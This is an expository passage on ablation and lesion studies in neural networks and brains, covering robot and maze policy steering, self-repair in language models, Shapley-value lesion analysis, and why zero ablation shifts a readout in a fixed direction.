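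*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives clearer evidence about what a group of units does. It studies a network that an earlier team had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

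A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of units that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. The researchers looked at the activations and picked out eleven channels that seemed to track the cheese. They tested these channels by *resampling*, which means replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese somewhere else should redirect the network.

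The researchers did this in 200 mazes, at the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. Activations from mazes with the cheese in a different place changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Both swaps disturb the same channels, so the difference must come mainly from the position of the cheese. The 11% shows that the channels also carry some other information.

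The researchers could also redirect the network by setting a single activation in one channel to 5.5. The network then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation. It could still navigate, and a constant push to one side could not have produced this behaviour, because reaching a place in a maze requires turning left at some points and right at others. The robot study has no comparable evidence that its groups of neurons carry information about the wire.

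The same experiments show the limits of specialisation in this network. In small mazes, changing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 for how readily the network took the path to the chosen square. Changing all eleven raised the score only to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, which implies that other parts of the network also respond to its position. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's representations of its goal are redundant and distributed.

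A further result casts doubt on the robot study's inference that a group's role is the opposite of the shift its removal causes. Mini's team computed how the presence of cheese in a maze changes a network's activations. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar pattern associated with the top right corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. An experimenter therefore cannot work out the effect of increasing a contribution simply by reversing the effect of removing it.

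### Steering robots by activating neurons

Since 2025, researchers have applied this kind of intervention to much larger robot controllers. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the toy in the basket", and produces movements. Developers usually build one by further training an existing image-and-text model on recordings of robots. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) searched two such models, OpenVLA and π0, for neurons that would predictably change a robot's movement.

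Their method relies on how one type of layer works. Each neuron in the layer has a fixed list of weights called a *value vector*. The layer multiplies each value vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. A value vector also makes some words more likely as the model's output and others less likely, so the researchers could label a neuron by the words that it favours most. They grouped neurons that favour words about slowness, for example, and set all their activations to the same constant, α. If a neuron's normal activation is aᵢ and its value vector is wᵢ, this changes the layer's output by

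Δ = Σ (α − aᵢ) wᵢ

where the sum covers the chosen neurons. Zero ablation is the case in which α is 0. Häon's team instead used values from 2 to 20 in simulation, so they were turning neurons on.

In the simulated tasks, activating "fast" neurons in OpenVLA made the robot's hand move 27.73% further on average than activating "slow" neurons. The largest difference for any setting was 148.54%. This comparison does not show how much of the difference came from speeding up rather than slowing down. The effect was uneven, with standardised effect sizes from 1.419 down to −0.091, which is slightly in the wrong direction. Activating "up" neurons had an average effect of 0.086 in the late layers and 0.007 in the early ones.

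The results on a real robot arm were more mixed. The researchers first trained π0 on their own demonstrations, which varied in height or speed but had no labels for the difference. Activating "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin along a lower path, and activating "slow" neurons made its movements smaller in a second task. Activating "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented its normal movements as high and fast. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified model's movements, while the researchers recorded what each modified version would have done at each step. This makes the step-by-step comparison fair, but it does not show how the arm behaves when the slowed version controls it.

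Randomly chosen neurons had little effect on the arm, which shows that the neurons' labels carried information about what they do. The robot study lacked this control. The intervention shifted the robot's behaviour in one direction rather than removing a specific ability. Activating some neurons was enough to slow the robot, but the model might have other ways to move slowly without them. The direction was also less dependable than in the robot study, since the researchers found that a neuron associated with "up" in one context may behave differently in another.

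*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) lists several further attempts to steer these models. It also describes LAVLA, a method that clusters the internal activity of another robot model, GR00T N1.5, one layer at a time. Patterns related to position, timing and motion separate in the middle layers. Like the first half of Yang's experiment, this method clusters activity, and removals would be needed to show whether the model depends on the separate patterns. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) tests causation by swapping activations between runs to find where newer models process changes in the wording of an instruction.

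### Opposite losses in a language model

Some researchers look inside language models for a counterpart of the brain's language network. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, looked for neurons tied to narrower concepts in GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters. For gender, they used 2,000 sentences with male stereotypes and 2,000 with female ones to build an average internal pattern for each set. They fed each pattern to the model and tried zeroing each neuron's contribution. They classed a neuron as male if removing it changed the probability of words such as "he" and "king" more than that of words such as "she" and "queen", and as female if it had the opposite effect.

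The researchers then gave the model short biographies and recorded whether it assigned a higher probability to masculine or feminine words coming next. The table shows how often the more probable words matched the person's gender.

| Neurons removed | Correct for men | Correct for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 male | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 11 male | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female | 97.6% | 13.9% |
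| 11 female | 96.5% | 2.9% |

Removing as few as eleven neurons produces what looks like a perfect double dissociation, but the test has only two possible answers. After losing the eleven male neurons, the model chose "female" for almost every biography (95% of the men and 99.2% of the women). A shift towards feminine words that ignores the text would make the model wrong about men and right about women even if it still had all its information about both. The result is therefore more like the robot that moves right whatever the camera shows than the network that lost faces and kept objects. Showing a selective loss would require two measurements that a single shift could not push in opposite directions.

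The researchers chose neurons whose removal changed the balance between masculine and feminine words. The test measures nearly the same balance, so this choice also made a shift likely. But the biographies were new, so the experiment does show that the shift carries over to new text.

On a second test, removing male neurons and removing female neurons had similar effects, not opposite ones. Kavuri and colleagues gave the model 561 pairs of sentences about Indian stereotypes. Before any removal, it preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3% of pairs. Removing eleven male neurons lowered this to 50.3%, and removing eleven female neurons lowered it to 50.1%. The researchers take this as evidence that the neurons held the bias. However, a model that could no longer distinguish the sentences would also score about 50%, and the similar effect of the two removals fits that explanation.

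Their experiment on hate speech shows only a drop in performance. They removed the ten neurons most closely tied to hateful language and asked the model to predict the last word of ten hateful sentences. The average probability of the correct word fell to about 1 in 190,000. Picking at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces would do better. Damage this severe could easily extend to ordinary sentences, which the test did not include.

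Kavuri and colleagues also removed whole clusters of neurons, formed with K-means. Accuracy fell for both genders, to 16.8% for men and 9.7% for women in the most damaging case. Since every biography receives one of two answers, these scores would mean that the model usually chose the wrong gender, which is hard to explain as a simple loss of knowledge. K-means had grouped the neurons only by how strongly they responded to the concept. Neurons that respond equally strongly can push the output in different directions, so there was little reason to expect each cluster to have a single function.

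## The view that function is spread over interacting units

In the experiments on specialised parts, researchers mostly removed one unit or group at a time and inferred its function from what went wrong. That inference can fail when parts interact. If either of two parts can do a job, removing one changes little, so each looks useless when tested alone. If a part only restrains another, removing it can do severe damage even though it contributes nothing to the task directly. On the distributed view, such interactions are so common in brains and networks that removing parts one at a time can't reveal what each does.

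### Removing every transistor in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can rarely check the conclusion of a lesion study, because nobody fully understands the brain being studied. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the method on the processor of the Apple I computer, which engineers do fully understand. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time and recorded which games would still start.

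Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Jonas and Kording describe the finding that some of these 385 are "Donkey Kong transistors" as "grossly misleading". A transistor helps with a simple operation such as addition, which any program might use. If disabling it stops only Donkey Kong, the other two games happen not to need it, but a fourth game might.

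The chip has specialised parts, including an arithmetic unit and registers that hold numbers, but it is a mistake to name a part after the task that fails without it. Jonas and Kording accept that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation, and that removing larger pieces, such as a whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. Yang's group largely avoided this naming mistake by testing each cluster on 20 tasks.

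### A network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, the neuroscientists Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag studied a network small enough to damage in thousands of ways. It has 19 neurons and 51 connections, and plays Space Invaders. Twelve neurons receive a compressed description of two frames of the game, and six output neurons each represent an action. An evolutionary algorithm produced the network by mutating and crossing candidates over many generations and keeping the best players. It could add and remove connections as well as adjust weights, so a neuron could connect to itself.

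The evolved network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,652 for a human. It scored only 175 when the researchers fed it noise, so it made some use of the picture.

They first removed each neuron in turn. Removing either of two input neurons did the most damage, removing either of two others improved the score, and removing neuron 0 had little effect. They then cut each connection in turn, and cutting the one from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. This is puzzling, because removing neuron 0 had little effect even though it also removes that connection and ten others.

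Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing. Input neuron −4 strongly excites it, and neuron 0's connection to itself inhibits it. Without this inhibition, neuron 0 becomes so active that the network keeps doing nothing and gets shot. Removing the whole neuron also removes the excitation, so this doesn't happen. Cutting only the connection from neuron −4 did no harm, and cutting it along with the self-connection restored the score.

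The self-connection is therefore essential only because of another connection that the network would perform better without. A list of single removals would put the self-connection at the top without showing this dependence. Adding a second measure, the change in correlations between neurons' activities, would have made the list look more reliable than it was. The removals that hurt the score most also tended to change these correlations most, but neither measure showed the interaction between the two connections.

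### Averaging over combined lesions

To take interactions into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine removing every part of a network and then restoring the parts one at a time in some order. Each part receives credit for the change in the score when it returns. Its Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order:

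φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, the sum covers all n! orders, S is the set of parts restored before part i, and v is the score with a given set of parts in place.

Suppose a network has three units. A and B each supply the same signal, which is worth 60 points, and having both is no better than having one. C supplies a different signal worth 30 points. The intact network scores 90.

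| Order of return | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Removing one unit at a time gives losses of 0, 0 and 30, which add up to only a third of the full score of 90. Keeping one unit at a time gives scores of 60, 60 and 30, which add up to 150. The Shapley values add up to exactly 90. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) compares the same three measures on a small model network and notes that they need not agree.

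The average also does not show how units interact. All three units have a value of 30, but removing C always lowers the score by 30 points, while removing A lowers it by 60 if B is missing and by nothing if B is present. Detecting this takes a further calculation for each pair. Treated as a single unit, A and B have a value of 60, and each has a value of 60 when the other is missing. The interaction is 60 − 60 − 60 = −60, and the negative sign means that the two overlap. A positive result would mean that they contribute more together than separately.

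Nineteen neurons can be restored to the network in about 10¹⁷ different orders, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons, and its self-connection first among the connections. The connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, because removing it along with other parts usually improved the score. This connection and neuron 0's self-connection had the strongest positive interaction of any pair.

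The new ranking measures something different from the old one, since a Shapley value is an average over networks that have typically lost half their parts. Someone who wants to know what neuron 0 does in the intact network may not care how it performs in these damaged ones. The self-connection's first place is also easier to explain than the neuron's, since removing the neuron removes both the inhibition and the excitation that makes the inhibition necessary. The researchers stress that the value measures how much a part contributes, not how. They found the mechanism by looking at individual connections and recording activity. They advise using single lesions to test definite hypotheses, with support from other methods, and relying on them less for mapping functions.

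Recording a unit's activity is also an unreliable way to judge its contribution. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, trained a network to continue a chaotic series of numbers and calculated each neuron's contribution over time. One neuron whose activity barely fluctuated made a large contribution, because later steps in the network transformed its signal. This is another reason to test clusters found from activity by removing their units, as Yang's group did.

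### When a second lesion undoes the first

Neuroscientists have known of a similar case in the brain since 1966. Sprague damaged a large area at the back of the cortex on one side in cats, which then failed to respond to things on the opposite side. He then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head, on the side opposite the first lesion. According to *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*, the cats partly recovered, and cutting the fibres that connect the two colliculi also helped. This recovery is now called the *Sprague effect*.

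Anyone who had studied only the first lesion would have concluded that the cats couldn't orient to that side without the missing cortex. Sprague thought the colliculus on the damaged side could still do the job, but the other colliculus was inhibiting it. Later experiments, described in *Seeing without a Scene*, used a toxin that disables the neurons of the colliculus but spares the fibres passing through it, and this did not produce the recovery. The inhibition comes from a deeper structure, the substantia nigra, whose fibres run through one colliculus on their way to the other. Sprague's second lesion had worked because it cut these fibres.

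The effect also occurs in people. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* mentions a patient who ignored the left side of space after damage to the right parietal lobe and recovered after a second lesion in the left frontal lobe. Such reports are rare, but second lesions must also rarely fall where they could reverse the first deficit, so the rarity of reports is weak evidence about how common the underlying interactions are.

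The brain also has pairs of areas that partly back each other up, like units A and B. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes animals that lost part of their primary visual cortex and could not detect spots of light in the matching part of the visual field. Within a month or two they could detect them again. Damage to the superior colliculus alone did not impair detection, but damage to both areas caused complete blindness in the part of the visual field that both lesions affected. The backup is only partial, since losing the cortex did impair detection at first. But someone who studied only the colliculus would have concluded that it plays no part in detection.

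### The robot researchers' later experiments

Richard Meyes and Tobias Meisen, who co-wrote the robot study, continued to ablate networks, and their later results fit less neatly with the idea that each group of neurons has its own role. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and removed units from a layer of 20, singly and in pairs. Removing some pairs did more damage than the two single removals added together. They concluded that the units in such a pair hold some of the same information, so either can stand in for the other.

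Redundancy would produce this result, but two units with no information in common could also produce it, because accuracy depends only on which digit has the highest output. Suppose the correct digit leads by 3 and each unit contributes 2 to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 1 and a correct answer, while removing both puts the correct digit behind by 1. Comparing the outputs themselves would be a better test of redundancy than counting correct answers.

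Some removals helped with one digit while hurting the rest. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7. Removing another two units together raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 points, more than the 3.14 and 0.45 points from removing them separately. Meyes and his co-authors suggest that training had led the network to get a few fives wrong in exchange for getting many other digits right. But accuracy on fives would also rise if the removals simply made the network more likely to answer "five", so we would need to know how often it gave that answer wrongly.

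They also removed a quarter of the filters (the sets of weights that convolutional layers apply across an image) from one of the two most important layers of VGG-19, a much larger image network. Retraining it for one pass through the training images brought it to within a percentage point of its original accuracy. Even after repeated damage had removed about 80% of a layer's filters, retraining brought it to within four points. This resembles the relearning in Franz's cats. It shows that other units can learn to perform the removed filters' function, but not that they were already performing it before the damage.

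The same paper reports units that look specialised. For example, removing one unit mainly impaired recognition of the digit 1. When the researchers trained 20 more networks from different random starts, the networks differed in how selectively their units represented each digit. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 claim that every newly trained network develops regions with the same functions, although the tasks and networks were different.

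The following year, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared three ways of judging a unit's importance: how active it is, how selectively it responds to one category, and how its removal affects accuracy. The measures picked out different sets of units, and the researchers concluded that none is sufficient alone. They also point out that removing a single unit can't distinguish a unit that matters in itself from one that lies on an important path through the network. Yet they found that the network represents some categories mainly in particular layers or groups of units. In a network that reads Japanese characters, removing units from the first layer cut accuracy on one character by 30.9 percentage points and on another by only 0.4.

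The experiment closest to the robot study is in *How Do You Act?* (Meyes, Schneider and Meisen, 2020). The researchers used the same training method, DDPG, and removed neighbouring units from the actor by zero ablation. This time they ran each damaged network on its task: swinging a pendulum upright, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, or keeping a pole balanced on a cart.

Many removals harmed performance, but some that took out 30% of a layer made no difference, and some improved it. Meyes and his co-authors suggest that certain units compete, so removing one side can help. Most units' activity in the pole-and-cart network correlated only weakly with the network's actions, but while the pole was balancing, a whole layer switched between two patterns of activity, one for each direction of the cart. The authors concluded that single units contribute as part of a "larger conglomerate".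 In 2018, they had instead attributed a separate direction to each group.

They still propose some specialisation. Damage to the first layer mainly affected the two swing-up tasks, and damage to the second mainly affected the two tasks with a cart, so they suggest that the first layer represents swinging and the second represents control of the cart. This evidence is weak because there were only three tasks and each had its own network. A stronger test would train one network on all the tasks and look for the same pattern of losses.

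### Selective units that hardly matter

If a unit responds almost exclusively to cats, it seems reasonable to think that the network needs it to recognise cats. A team at DeepMind tested whether such selectivity predicts importance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, calculated each unit's average activity for every category and then its selectivity:

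selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the category that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other categories. The result is 0 if the unit responds equally to every category and 1 if it responds to only one.

In a network that recognises digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks that classify small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. But damage here means the loss over all categories combined. Removing a unit that matters only for recognising the digit 1 has a limited effect on that total, so a low correlation is compatible with units that matter a great deal for their own category.

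Removing units one at a time may also have understated the importance of selective ones. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), another team confirmed the result for single units but found signs of a mild benefit from selectivity when they removed many units together. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units matter for learning early in training. Ablating units in a trained network would miss this, because a unit can help the network learn and later become dispensable.

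Morcos and colleagues also found that reliance on individual units depends on what a network has learned. Networks trained on images with wrong labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share that dropout had switched off during training. This is further reason to credit dropout for the robot network's tolerance of damage.

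### Self-repair in language models

Interactions can hide the importance of parts in language models too. *Attention heads* are components of these models that move information from one word's position to another's. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Three heads are largely responsible for copying her name to the output.

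Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the intact model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*, although no weights change.

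A backup can be completely invisible in the intact network. Suppose unit s has an activation of 1, unit b computes max(0, 1 − 2s), and the output is s + b. With s in place, 1 − 2s is −1, so b is inactive and removing it changes nothing. Without s, b has an activation of 1 and the output stays the same. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can be indistinguishable from a useless unit if we know only its activation, the effect of removing it alone, and the output's sensitivity to it in the intact network. Finding it requires removing something else first.

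Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head in the intact model and again after removing the three main heads, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.94. When the researchers first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. The method also beat random choices of heads in eight other models.

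*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguished two ways in which a second component can mask the removal of a first. It can step in when the first is missing, or it can oppose the first all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a version of constant opposition as a rival explanation of self-repair. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the output and a *counterweight* subtracts 6 in response, for a total of 4. Without the neuron, the counterweight has nothing to oppose, so the output is 0. The output has fallen by 4 instead of 10, which looks like compensation even though no backup has switched on.

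To test this, Ahmad and colleagues weakened a signal gradually instead of deleting it. A dormant backup should do nothing at first and then switch on, while a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. Seven heads in GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit also responded roughly linearly, as counterweights. However, the researchers chose the 81 components because their weights favour words for truth or falsehood, so the proportion may not hold for others. They also accept that another smooth curve might fit the responses as well as a line does.

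Both mechanisms may operate in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one after another, ten attention heads that the model Pythia-410M uses to retrieve earlier text. Backup heads responded more strongly with each removal, while heads that had been suppressing the copied text gradually stopped.

Removing two units together can do less damage than the sum of removing each alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tested 20 pairs of features in a model of gene activity in cells, with both features in each pair taken from the same biological pathway. Removing both had less effect than the sum of the single removals for every pair, with a median ratio of 0.74. The paper calls this pattern redundancy, but Meyes and his co-authors used that word for the opposite pattern. When either of two parts can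 do a job, removing both does more damage than the sum of the single removals. It does less when the parts form a chain, because removing one part already stops the chain and removing a second adds little.

### Whether specialised parts can interact

Redundancy makes specialised parts harder to find, but it doesn't make them less specialised. A person can live with one kidney, yet each kidney has a specific function. Units A and B in the three-unit example are likewise both specialised for the same signal, although this only shows when both are removed together. A part whose function is restraint can also be specialised, as with the self-connection in the Space Invaders network, which keeps one action from taking over.

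The distributed view combines two claims, and the first has much better evidence than the second. The first is that removing one part at a time can give a badly wrong picture of what the parts do, as it did in the Space Invaders network and the language models. The second is that function is spread over many parts. Fakhar and Hilgetag's own results give this little support, because they traced the network's performance to a small set of elements whether they lesioned them one at a time or in combination. Ahmad and colleagues also found that one or two neurons accounted for more than half of each model's effect on its verdict about a statement.

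Shapley values can also reveal specialisation. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied them to Mixtral 8x7B, an older language model with eight subnetworks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. Removing one expert in the first layer cut average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in that layer made no significant difference. On school mathematics problems, removing the 70 least important experts reduced accuracy about as much as removing a single important one. Early experts contributed to every kind of task, and later ones to particular domains, such as arithmetic or identifying languages. The analysis took almost nine days on one processor, even with only 1,000 sampled orderings of the experts, so the method is hard to apply to individual neurons in a large model.

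How widely a function is spread also depends on training. Dixit and colleagues trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise digits, and penalised large weights in some of the networks. Removing the 40 most important neurons reduced accuracy to chance level in the penalised networks, while the unpenalised networks still classified half the digits correctly. The penalty had concentrated the function in a few neurons that helped recognise several digits.

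The strongest evidence that function is spread over interacting units comes from parts that matter because they work together. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks attention heads by how much of their information is available only in combination with other heads, rather than duplicated elsewhere. Adding noise to the top-ranked quarter harmed performance more than disturbing random heads or the most redundant ones, so some heads still matter much more than others.

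Many neuroscientists now accept both specialisation and interaction. *Beyond one-to-one mappings* describes the brain as a network of "distributed yet functionally specialized systems". *From Action to Cognition* adds that lesion studies have mainly identified the components of mental abilities, and that a component need not occupy one area. This view keeps specialisation but gives up localisation, which the robot study claimed to have found.

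The case against single removals weakens the robot study's claims about what each group of neurons is for, but it does little to explain why the shifts had a fixed direction. The ten groups belonged to one layer, whose units don't send signals to each other and feed directly into the outputs. Removing one group therefore can't activate a backup in another group or release that group from inhibition. For a still image, the effects of removing two groups should roughly add up. Ten groups have only 1,024 combinations, so Lillian and colleagues could have checked every one. Interactions could matter more once the robot moves, because each action changes the next photograph, and the remaining groups may then correct an error caused by the removal.

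## The view that the fixed direction comes from the output layer

Each removal in the robot study shifted the action in the same direction on every image. The readout offers a simple explanation, because it multiplies each final hidden unit by the same weight whatever the image. Interactions between units don't explain the fixed direction. The derivation that follows is this reference's own analysis, and Lillian and colleagues do not discuss this explanation.

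### Removing one unit

Write the robot's sideways output as

y = g(c + v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + vₙhₙ(x))

Here x is the camera image, hᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on that image, vᵢ is the unit's readout weight and c is the readout's constant. The function g keeps the output within its limits. The argument requires only that g is *monotone*, meaning that a larger sum never gives a smaller output.

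Zero ablation of unit i removes its term from the sum, so the sum changes by −vᵢhᵢ(x). A ReLU activation is never negative, so on every image this change is either zero or has the opposite sign to vᵢ. Since g is monotone, the output cannot move in the opposite direction to the sum, so the image affects the size of the output's shift but not its direction.

This argument does not depend on training. A network with random weights would steer the robot badly, but removing any one unit from its last hidden layer would still shift the output in a single direction. The turning output has its own weights, so the same removal might shift the sideways step to the right and the turn to the left. Each shift would be in the same direction for every image.

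The argument requires that activations are never negative, because otherwise a unit could push the output left on one image and right on another. It also requires that the unit feeds directly into the output, so the argument does not cover earlier layers.

### Removing a group

The robot study removed groups of units, and a group can contain both positive and negative readout weights. Its units then partly cancel one another, and the balance may change from image to image. To see when the direction stays the same, split each activation into its mean over the test images, mᵢ, and its deviation from that mean, dᵢ(x). Removing the group changes the sum by

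−Σ vᵢmᵢ − Σ vᵢdᵢ(x)

where both sums cover the units in the group. The first part, which comes from the group's *constant push*, is the same for every image. The second part varies and averages zero. The direction is the same on every image if the variation is never large enough to overcome the constant push.

Suppose a group has three units, with weights towards "left" of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. On a left curve their activations are 2, 1 and 1, so the group contributes (0.5 × 2) − (0.2 × 1) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.9 towards the left. On a straight wire the activations are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the group contributes 0.6. On a right curve they are 1, 1.5 and 1, and it contributes 0.3. Zero ablation removes these contributions, so it shifts the sum by −0.9, −0.6 and −0.3, always to the right. The constant part of the contribution is 0.6, and the variation around it never exceeds 0.3.

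A small change in the weights can make the direction of the shift vary between images. If the second weight were −0.5 instead of −0.2, the contributions would be 0.6, 0.3 and −0.15. Removing the group would then shift the output right on the first two images and left on the third.

Removing a group of neurons is therefore likely, but not guaranteed, to shift the output in a fixed direction. Similar images make a fixed direction more likely because they produce similar activations. The robot study's images were probably very similar, since each showed a piece of wire just ahead of the same camera.

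### The same group under mean ablation

Mean ablation replaces each activation with its mean, mᵢ, so it removes only the variation and keeps the constant contribution. In the example, the mean activations are 1.5, about 1.17 and about 0.83, which together contribute 0.6.

| | Left curve | Straight wire | Right curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution towards left | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
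| Shift under zero ablation | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Shift under mean ablation | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |

The average shift under mean ablation is zero for any weights and activations, if we measure it before the output function and over the same images used to compute the means. This is because each neuron's deviations from its mean average to zero, and so does any weighted sum of them. Unless the shift is zero on every image, it must be negative on some and positive on others. The output function can change the size of these shifts, but it can't reverse them.

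Mean ablation over the robot study's 24 images therefore could not have shifted the output in the same direction on all of them, whatever the groups had learned. The fixed direction depends on using zero as the replacement value. Checking this would not require new ablations, because for a layer that feeds directly into the readout, the shift under mean ablation, measured before the output function, is the shift under zero ablation minus its average over the images.

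### A push and a response

Suppose the rest of the network contributes a steady −0.6. The intact sums are then 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the robot steers left on a left curve, goes straight on a straight wire and steers right on a right curve. After zero ablation of the three units, the sum is −0.6 on every image, and the robot always steers right. After mean ablation, the sum is 0, and the robot always goes straight. In both cases the robot can no longer follow the wire, because these were the only units that responded to it. Under the robot study's rule, a group's role is the opposite of the shift its removal causes, so this group's role would be to push left. That description leaves out the group's useful function, which is to adjust the steering to the wire.

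A second group might contribute 0.6 on every image, regardless of the wire. Zero ablation would then shift the output to the right by the same amount each time, and mean ablation would change nothing. Removing either group would shift the output right on every image, so the direction of the shift does not show which group does all the steering and which does none. Measuring how the size of the shift changes with the wire would distinguish them.

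If every group in the robot network pushes the output by a large constant amount, the pushes must roughly cancel, or the intact robot could not steer both ways. Large opposing contributions are common in much bigger networks. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up what the components of eighteen language models contribute for and against the word the model predicts. The median total of the contributions against that word was seven times the net amount in its favour. Removing the contributions on one side can shift the output a long way, even if the removed part contains little information about the input.

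### What to put in place of a removed unit

Researchers who study language models have argued for years about what value to give an ablated unit. The main objection to zero is that it can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) say in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations in these models are seldom zero. A drop in performance after zero ablation therefore doesn't show whether the unit was important or the unusual state caused the damage. They consider mean ablation less harmful, although an average can also be a value that never occurs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but repeats its main experiments with means, because zero is an arbitrary value for the model.

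Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablating a component. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm from the replacement value, which may make the network process the input as if it were a different one or combine signals that never occur together. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On a name-prediction task in GPT-2 Small, the best constant for the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. Most of the damage from zero ablation was thus due to the replacement value rather than to lost information.

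This objection is weaker against the robot study. In a language model, later layers process the altered signal and may behave unusually as a result, but only a weighted sum and the output function come after the robot's last hidden layer. Zero is also an ordinary activation for a ReLU unit, and dropout set random units to zero throughout training. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation measures deletion more accurately in networks trained with dropout. *The Hydra Effect* describes zero as an unusual state mainly for networks trained without dropping layers.

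However, zero ablation can mislead even when zero is within the component's normal range. The readout only adds up its inputs, so it can't compensate for the lost push. Li and Janson show that when everything after a component is linear, its mean is the replacement that changes the output least, measured by the average squared change. In the worked example, the average squared change before the output function is 0.42 for zero ablation and 0.06 for mean ablation, so by this measure six-sevenths of the effect of zero ablation comes from removing the constant push.

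Ahmad and colleagues place replacement values on a scale that helps to explain the fixed direction. Take a unit with activation a on one input and a′ on a contrasting input, and let m be the midpoint between them. Replacing a with v gives the unit a *dose* of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and a dose of −1 gives the unit its activation from the other input. In the worked example, the first unit's activation is 2 on a left curve and 1 on a right curve. Zero ablation is a dose of −3 on the left curve, which pushes the activation well past its right-curve value. On the right curve it is a dose of +3, which exaggerates the unit's existing right-curve signal. In both cases the unit behaves as if responding to an extreme right curve, because zero is below both of its normal activations.

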